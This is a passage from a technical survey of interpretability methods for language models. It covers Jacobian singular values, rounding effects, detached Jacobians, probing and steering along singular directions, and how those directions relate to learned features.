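The measured limit of 10⁻¹⁰ is well below the float32 value in this table because some coordinates are much closer to zero, where the spacing is finer. If the 4,096 coordinates followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, about ten of them would be within 0.00003 of zero, and a step of 10⁻¹⁰ would change these. A step of 10⁻¹¹ would change only about one. The first visible effect should therefore appear at around 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻¹⁰, as it did in the experiment. Most directions have coordinates of similar size, so the limit is nearly the same for all of them, whatever their singular values.

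Once a coordinate changes, later calculations can round differently too. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) uses the standard model of rounding, in which the computed result of each basic operation is the exact result times 1 + δ, where |δ| is at most the precision of the number format. Later layers can amplify these errors.

Islam and colleagues tested Llama with sweeps of tiny steps on 100 harmful requests and 100 general questions. The largest output change they observed was about 10⁻⁴ for the harmful requests and 0.015 for the general questions. Dividing an output error of 10⁻⁴ by a step of 10⁻¹⁰ gives an apparent gain of one million. The true effect of that step along v_1 would be only about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the error would hide it.

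This gives the three regimes they describe: very short steps have no effect, somewhat longer ones mainly change the rounding errors, and still longer ones have effects larger than those errors. If the rounding error is 10⁻⁴, the effect of a step along v_1 would equal it at a length of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, and the effect of a step along v_50 at about 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. The same regimes appeared with bfloat16 and float64, but at different step lengths.

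Tests on more prompts showed the same mixture of stability and sudden jumps in Llama and GPT-OSS-20B. Most of the consecutive tiny steps changed nothing, so the median change was exactly zero in both models. The average change per unit of step length was still between 2.6 × 10⁵ and 8.8 × 10⁶, because the rare jumps were divided by a tiny step length.

### What rounding changes in the interpretation

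Islam and colleagues conclude that the stability limits contradict classical conditioning theory, but they also say, more accurately, that their finite-step results don't describe the exact mathematical derivative. Their limit measures when any bit of the output first changes, not how much the output changes, so similar limits for v_1 and v_4096 don't mean that the two directions matter equally. The singular values of J still describe the smooth function that the software approximates.

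Rounding can change which token ranks first when two tokens are almost tied. The researchers chose an embedding that gave the top two tokens nearly equal logits and then tested a fine grid of small changes around it. Neighbouring grid points had different top tokens about 16% of the time. The result was similar whether the grid used v_1 with v_2 or v_1 with v_4096, but every grid included v_1, so this test can't isolate the effect of a low-gain direction.

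Ordinary predictions are less fragile. In the sweeps, the average gap between the top two logits ranged from 0.54 to 0.98. In three of the four combinations of model and prompt collection, the smallest gap during the sweep matched the average to four decimal places.

Averaging can recover some of the true gains. Islam and colleagues added random changes of about 10⁻⁹ along the tested direction so that the rounding errors differed between runs. They then compared the average outputs with and without the main step. For the top direction, a single run gave an estimate above 900, although no true gain at that point can exceed σ_1. Averaging ten runs lowered the estimate to about 600, and it stayed there with 100 runs.

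These numbers are roughly consistent with random error orthogonal to the true response. A response of 615 and an error of 660 would combine to give √(615² + 660²) ≈ 900. Averaging 100 runs would divide the error by 10, giving an estimate of about 619. Smaller gains need many more runs. For v_50, about 450 runs would only reduce the error to the size of the true gain, 31.1, and for v_4096 the method would be useless.

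### The detached Jacobian

The Jacobian J describes how the output changes with the input embedding, but it doesn't generally reconstruct the output itself. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) develops a modified version that does, called the detached Jacobian. It holds some of the model's internal quantities constant for a particular prompt, so the remaining calculation is linear.

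The Swish function, which some models use in their feed-forward blocks, multiplies x by sigmoid(x), a number between 0 and 1. At x = 2, sigmoid(x) is 0.88, so the output is 1.76. The ordinary derivative is 1.09 because it includes the change in the sigmoid, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18 instead of 1.76. If we hold the sigmoid fixed at 0.88, the derivative is also 0.88, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct output.

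Golden does the same with the attention weights and the normalization scales. The prediction then becomes a sum with one matrix for each input embedding:

y = J⁺_1 x_1 + J⁺_2 x_2 + … + J⁺_n x_n

Freezing the normalization scale removes the zero described above. In the example with h = (3, 4), the ordinary Jacobian of the normalization has singular values of 0.28 and 0, while the detached Jacobian, which treats the scale as constant, has 0.28 twice. A small step along h would change the detached output but not the real one. The detached singular values therefore describe how the frozen calculation builds this particular output, not how strongly the real output responds to small changes in the prompt.

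*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a later version of the work, reports a relative reconstruction error below 10⁻¹³ in float64 for Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. But accuracy alone can't show that the chosen matrices have meaningful singular vectors, because many different matrices could reconstruct the same output. In a gated feed-forward block, for example, two factors depend on x, and freezing a different part of their product would give another matrix that reconstructs the output exactly.

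The map from an input embedding to the output has only a few large singular values. Across 100 short phrases, the average stable rank for the first token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B, so the largest singular value accounted for most of the sum of the squared singular values. The two averages don't describe the same kind of token, because Llama's first token is a special beginning-of-text marker that Qwen doesn't use.

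To interpret the directions, Golden compares the right singular vectors with the rows of W_E and multiplies the left ones by W_U. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the top right singular vectors in Llama 3.2 3B matched words from the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", along with some unrelated tokens. The tokens for the left ones included "most" (the model's prediction) and "first".

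In Qwen 3 14B, the words for the leading directions were unintelligible in early layers but clearly related to bridges by layer 25. Later layers added words such as "coast", "deck" and "span", as well as the predicted word "only". The clearest comparison across 100 phrases gave a more modest result. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* found that in 21 of them, the first left singular vectors of Llama and Qwen both contained common words that could plausibly come next, such as "the" and "a" after "To see".

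To test whether these matrices affect generation, Golden computed one for "The Golden Gate" at an intermediate layer and applied it to other prompts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden reports one example for each of three models, so the results don't show how reliably the method works.

Golden warns that the matrices are accurate only at the exact embeddings used to compute them and can be extremely different a short distance away. This matters more for predicting the effect of replacing a token than for explaining a finished prediction, because a replacement moves the embedding much further than an infinitesimal step.

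### Singular defects in single layers

A similar approach can explain the very long vectors that many models create at the first token, including the attention sinks in Llama 2. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2025) approximates each layer with a fixed matrix. It fits the nonlinear part of the feed-forward block by least squares instead of differentiating it, so these matrices are not Jacobians.

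In Llama 2 7B, the long vectors all point in nearly the same direction, with an average angle of 3.1 degrees between them. The leading left singular vector of the matrix is 6.05 degrees from that direction for layer 2, which creates the long vectors, and 2.93 degrees for layer 31, which removes them. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so the same direction can fit both the layer that adds the long vector and the one that cancels it.

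In layer 2's feed-forward block, only one input direction, the leading right singular vector of the fitted matrix, produces a very large output. Tokens in the first position have a component of about 1.5 along this direction, and the block increases their average length from 3.49 to 932.25. In the second position, the same tokens usually have a much smaller component, and their length stays normal. When Wang and colleagues removed the component just before the block, the long vectors disappeared, but the model produced random text.

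## Why are probing directions taken from a singular spectrum, and how should they be chosen?

Wang and colleagues stopped Llama 2 7B from producing very long vectors by removing a component along a direction they had already identified. In most experiments, researchers don't know in advance which directions matter, so they have to choose some to test. They change an input or internal vector along each of these probing directions and measure how the output changes.

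Trying every direction is impossible. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, there are 2^4096 directions whose coordinates are all either 1/64 or −1/64, a number with 1,234 digits. For small steps we don't need most of them, because the model's response is nearly linear. If a unit direction v is the mixture c_1 v_1 + … + c_d v_d of the Jacobian's right singular vectors, then

|J v|² = c_1² σ_1² + … + c_d² σ_d²

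Any set of d perpendicular directions is enough to compute J v, but singular vectors also produce perpendicular responses, so the squared gain of a combination has no cross terms. In the Llama-3.1-8B spectrum above, a direction halfway between v_1 and v_2 should have a gain of √((615.3² + 386.9²)/2), or about 514. This formula works only for the Jacobian's own singular vectors, because the model's responses to those of W_E need not be perpendicular.

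Because singular vectors are ordered by singular value, researchers can also use them to test whether an effect depends on that value. Islam and colleagues, for example, sampled five directions ranging from v_1 to v_4096. If the singular value determined the effect, the effect should have shrunk from each direction to the next.

SVD needs no labelled examples. A common alternative is a linear probe, a classifier that learns to recognise a property such as past tense from a model's internal vectors. A probe can find only properties that someone has thought to label. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella add in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) that it may also pick up information that the vectors contain but the model doesn't use.

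### Matching the matrix to the question

Each matrix has its own leading directions, so the choice of matrix depends on the question:

| Question | Matrix to decompose | What a large singular value means |
|---|---|---|
| How do the tokens in the vocabulary differ? | W_E, usually centred | Token embeddings spread widely along the direction |
| Which changes to an embedding in this prompt affect the output most? | The Jacobian for that prompt and position | A small step along the direction moves the output far |
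| Which changes to the final vector move the logits most? | W_U, with the final normalization weights folded in | A step along the direction changes the logits a lot |
| What varies most while the model reads text? | The covariance matrix of its internal vectors | Those vectors differ a lot between contexts |

The covariance matrix is the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ over many internal vectors h with mean μ. Its singular values are the variances along its singular directions. A large variance along a direction doesn't guarantee a large effect on the output, since later layers may not use that direction.

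Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, show how much the choice of vectors can matter. They studied 27 concepts, such as male versus female and country versus capital, using pairs of words that differ in that respect. For each concept, they averaged the difference within each pair twice, once with the words' rows in W_U and once with the model's internal vectors in its last layer. They then measured where each average lay among the singular directions of W_U.

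In the four models where the rows were compared, the concept differences leaned towards the leading directions more than differences between random pairs of tokens did. But in 14 of 17 models, the concept differences between internal vectors lay further towards the trailing end than random directions did. Two Llama 3.2 models showed almost no difference from random directions, and in OLMoE the concept differences lay further towards the leading end. In most of these models, someone who searched only the leading directions of W_U would therefore miss much of how the last layer represents these concepts.

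Subtracting paired vectors cancels whatever they share, and this alone could remove the leading components. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the test with sparse dictionary features and with linear probes in a few models, and found that these directions also leaned towards the trailing end of the spectrum.

### A protocol for testing directions

The earlier results suggest these steps for an experiment on singular directions:

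1. Sample the whole spectrum, with extra directions near both ends, where singular values usually change fastest. In Llama-3.1-8B, Acharya and colleagues could identify a word's part of speech with 64.1% accuracy from the leading 10% of W_U's directions and 62.5% from the trailing 10%. The trailing directions held only 1.8% of the total squared length of the rows, compared with 27.5% for the leading ones, so a test of the leading directions alone would have missed nearly as much information as it found.

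2. Where singular values are close together, test bands, because the individual vectors there are unstable. One can draw several random unit vectors inside the band and average their effects.

3. Try both signs. For very short steps, moving along −v reverses the effect of moving along v, but longer steps can behave differently. Half the difference between the two outputs, (f(x + εv) − f(x − εv))/2, cancels the part of the response that is the same for both signs, including the effect of curvature.

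4. Give all changes the same length. The prediction change K grows roughly with the square of a short step, so a direction tested with a step twice as long would look four times as effective. Xu matched lengths in this way when comparing the bottom band of W_U with random subspaces.

5. Vary the step size. Very short steps can disappear in rounding errors, and long ones can take the model far from any state it normally reaches. The distance between two real internal vectors, or between two tokens' embeddings, provides a useful scale.

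6. Compare with random directions, using several draws. Otherwise, it's unclear whether an effect is specific to the direction or would follow any change of that size.

7. Measure the prediction change K, because the logit distance can rank directions differently, and report how K varies between prompts. An average can hide a strong effect on a few of them.

### The choice of random directions

Comparing with random directions is difficult because there are several ways to draw them. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested some of these on about 2 million tokens of web text. They shifted GPT-2 small's residual stream just before layer 6 by distances from 0 to 101 and measured the average change in the model's predictions. For scale, two real vectors at that point are about 82 apart on average.

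The simplest way to choose a random direction is isotropically, with every direction in the space equally likely. But a model's internal vectors vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose they have a variance of 100 in each of two dimensions and 1 in each of the other 98. Isotropic directions have 2% of their squared length in the two high-variance dimensions. Differences between random vectors with the same covariance as the real ones have about 67% (200/298) there.

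Lee and Heimersheim found that these covariance-matched directions changed GPT-2's predictions considerably more than isotropic ones. Differences between two real internal vectors had almost the same effect as the covariance-matched ones.

Earlier work by Heimersheim and Mendel instead moved each vector x towards another vector y. The direction y − x contains −x, so the step also removes part of x. Such steps had larger effects than steps along the difference between two unrelated vectors. In the earlier experiments, moving towards a real vector had a stronger effect than moving towards a random one with the same covariance, which suggested that real directions were special. Most of that advantage disappeared when Lee and Heimersheim left out −x.

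The choice of baseline also affects how harmful a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction errors appear. Gurnee had found that replacing a vector with its reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions far more than an isotropic random change of the same length. Covariance-matched changes were about as harmful as the reconstruction errors at layer 6, although the agreement varied at other layers.

Results were similar for steps along the features themselves. Every type of feature tested changed predictions more than isotropic steps did, but only some types changed them more than covariance-matched steps did. Features from dictionaries that use fewer features per vector had larger effects. In a blog post on the same experiments, Daniel (2024) notes that these features might simply lie closer to the directions in which GPT-2's internal vectors vary most.

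For an input embedding, the difference between two randomly chosen token embeddings is a natural covariance-matched direction. Such differences have most of their length in the leading directions of the centred W_E, so on their own they would be a poor control for testing whether leading directions matter more. It makes sense to report both an isotropic baseline, which shows whether a direction is unusual among all possible directions, and a matched baseline, which shows whether it is unusual among the differences between token embeddings in the vocabulary.

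### How much of a random change reaches the output?

A random direction has most of its length spread over directions with small singular values. *JIVE* (2026) gives this as the reason random changes hardly alter the pictures produced by image-generation models. In two of the models it tested, the Jacobian's singular values fell rapidly after the first few.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* reports experiments that added random perpendicular directions to a steering vector. Classifiers that scored the generated text for traits such as formality and politeness detected little difference. The paper's explanation is that an estimated 86% to 94% of a random change falls in the Jacobian's null space, the set of directions that have no first-order effect on the output.

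The estimate comes from the wrong matrix for this purpose. It counts the directions along which internal vectors varied noticeably over 200 prompts, finding 57 in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and 139 in one layer of Qwen2.5-3B. A model could still respond to a direction along which those vectors barely varied, and the paper acknowledges that the estimate wasn't checked against the Jacobian. If each prompt contributed one vector, the 200 vectors could vary in at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would look unused regardless of how the model behaved. The published figure of 94.3% unused also seems to be an arithmetic error, since 57 used directions out of 4,096 would leave 98.6% unused.

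Even a correct estimate wouldn't show that random changes are harmless. The average squared gain of a random unit direction is

(σ_1² + σ_2² + … + σ_d²)/d

Suppose a Jacobian has one singular value of 100 and 99 singular values of 1. On average, 99% of a random direction's squared length lies along singular vectors with a gain of 1, but the root-mean-square gain over random directions is √(10,099/100), or about 10.

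The paper's measurements show that random changes do reach the logits. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as v moved the logits between 0.54 and 1.05 times as far as v had. Replacing v with a random vector of the same length moved them further, as the paper emphasises, but replacement is also a longer step. Replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length is a step √2 times as long as adding one, so if the logits moved equally far per unit of step length, the change from adding would be 0.71 times the change from replacing. The measured ratios were 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 for Llama.

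A narrower part of the argument, that random changes move many logits without consistently pushing the text towards one trait, is still plausible, but the trait scores are only weak evidence for it. The paper describes the vectors added in that test as length 1 but doesn't give the length of v, so the changes may have been relatively small.

### Steering along leading and trailing directions

If leading and trailing directions have different functions, steering along them should have different side effects. Acharya and colleagues tested this by splitting each concept difference into components along the leading 10%, middle 80% and trailing 10% of W_U's singular directions. They added one component at a time to the residual stream at four layers, starting halfway through the model, and measured the increase in perplexity on ten Wikipedia passages.

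They call the leading directions "high-variance", but the variance is among the output rows, not the model's internal vectors. They also did not centre the rows, so part of this "variance" comes from the average row.

| Model | Steering strength | Perplexity increase, leading 10% | Perplexity increase, trailing 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 4.8% | 1.8% |
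| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 779% | 225% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 383% | 223% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 11% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20 | 82% | About 197,000% |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | About 18,000% | About 59,000% |

In Gemma and the two Llama models, steering along the leading directions did more damage at the strengths shown. Acharya and colleagues suggest that these directions carry more grammatical information, so disturbing them makes the text less fluent. In Qwen, however, the trailing component did much more damage at the higher strength, and in Mistral the differences were not statistically significant.

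The smallest steps give the most useful comparisons, because when perplexity rises by 383%, to nearly five times its original value, the model is badly disrupted whichever component caused the increase. Acharya and colleagues chose which strengths to emphasise after seeing the full results, and in Llama-3.1-8B the difference was no longer significant at a strength of 10. They don't describe rescaling the components to equal lengths, so some components could have done more damage just because they were longer.

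The steering test also has no random subspace for comparison. Acharya and colleagues did use a good random control elsewhere in the same work. They had expected the singular directions of W_U to help transfer concepts between languages, so they compared them with random directions that had the same singular values. The real directions improved on a standard method in 50.3% of cases and the random ones in 51.0%, so any benefit came from the sizes of the singular values, not from the directions.

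### Reading other weight matrices through the vocabulary

Researchers can also try to interpret a direction before testing its effect. The matrices inside a model's layers have singular vectors in the same space as the embeddings, so multiplying one of these vectors by the embedding matrix gives a score for every token. In GPT-2 medium, the highest-scoring tokens often share a theme. One attention head in layer 22 has separate directions for writing, recording, newspapers and social media. With random matrices, the highest-scoring tokens share no theme, so the themes don't come from the embedding matrix alone.

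Labelling the first 40 directions of one feed-forward matrix in each of the model's 24 layers takes a person about six hours. GPT-3 can do it faster. It labelled the first 30 directions of the feed-forward matrices in three GPT-2 models and found a theme in roughly 70% to 80% of the directions. But GPT-3 tended to invent themes for lists that had none, and a second prompt that checked its answers only partly corrected this. The human labels also became less clear at later directions, while the share of directions in which GPT-3 found a theme stayed about the same.

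Both signs matter in these lists. The first direction usually has the most common tokens at one end and the least common at the other. In another layer-22 head, words for fire and words for ice have opposite signs. Deleting the direction for fire from that head lowers the probability of "fire" after a prompt where that word is expected, while deleting a direction for ice raises that probability. However, deleting a direction from one head or layer rarely changes the model's overall behaviour, because the processing is spread over many layers.

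A readable list is therefore a useful hypothesis about a direction, but not evidence of how much the model relies on it. The model may also rely on a direction whose list is unreadable. This method works poorly for the matrices that determine where a head attends, perhaps because many heads respond to positions or repeated tokens instead of topics.

### Are singular vectors the model's own features?

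The main objection to all of these methods is that singular vectors may not match the model's features, the directions it uses to represent particular properties. Singular vectors must be perpendicular to each other even when the features are not. Suppose half the tokens have a feature in the direction a = (1, 0) and the other half have one in the direction b = (0.6, 0.8). SVD returns the directions of a + b and a − b, the average and difference of the two features, rather than a or b.

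SVD also finds too few directions if a model has more features than dimensions. A model can store 10,000 features in 768 dimensions if only a few are active at once, because they then interfere only slightly, but SVD can return at most 768 directions. A feature may use only one side of a direction, so one singular vector can combine two features, such as fire on one side and ice on the other.

These problems may be less serious for small matrices used for a specific task. Franco and colleagues studied the matrix Ω that an attention head uses to compare two tokens. In a toy model with 20 features in 10 dimensions, they trained a head to attend when one feature was present in the current token and another in an earlier token. Ω had one large singular value, whose singular vectors lined up with those two features. When the head had to recognise 20 pairs of features, in a model with 100 features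 in 50 dimensions, all the features in those pairs lined up with singular vectors.

They also proved that, for a single pair, the singular vector on each side points along

Σ⁻¹x

where x is the feature the head looks for and Σ is the sum of wwᵀ over all the features w. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, this is the direction of x. In the example with a and b, a head looking for a would have the singular vector (0.8, −0.6), which is 37 degrees from a and perpendicular to b. It doesn't match the feature, but it shows how the head can detect a while ignoring b.

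This theory predicts that a head's attention to a token pair depends on only a few singular directions, and Franco and colleagues found evidence for this in GPT-2 and Pythia. *Beyond Components* (2025) similarly found that most heads in a known GPT-2 circuit were strongly active along only a few singular directions. Rescaling selected directions reversed the model's choice of gendered pronouns.

Neither result carries over directly to W_E. A head can use its few dimensions for only the features relevant to its function, whereas the embedding matrix has to store every distinction between tokens that later layers might use. The singular vectors of W_E are therefore more likely to combine several features.

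Another reply is that many questions don't require the singular vectors to be features. The leading singular vector of a Jacobian is the input direction to which the output is most sensitive for that prompt, whether or not it has a simple meaning. The objection matters when a researcher also claims that the vector has such a meaning, for example by calling it "the direction for past tense".

Sparse dictionaries are in principle better suited to finding the features themselves, because they can have more directions than the space has dimensions. However, they take a lot of compute to train and may not capture everything the model uses. Moving a real internal vector in GPT-2 often barely changes the output up to a certain distance, after which the output changes faster. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that artificial vectors built from dictionary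 features lacked this stable region, even when the features appeared in realistic combinations, so a list of features and their strengths leaves out something that affects how GPT-2 responds.
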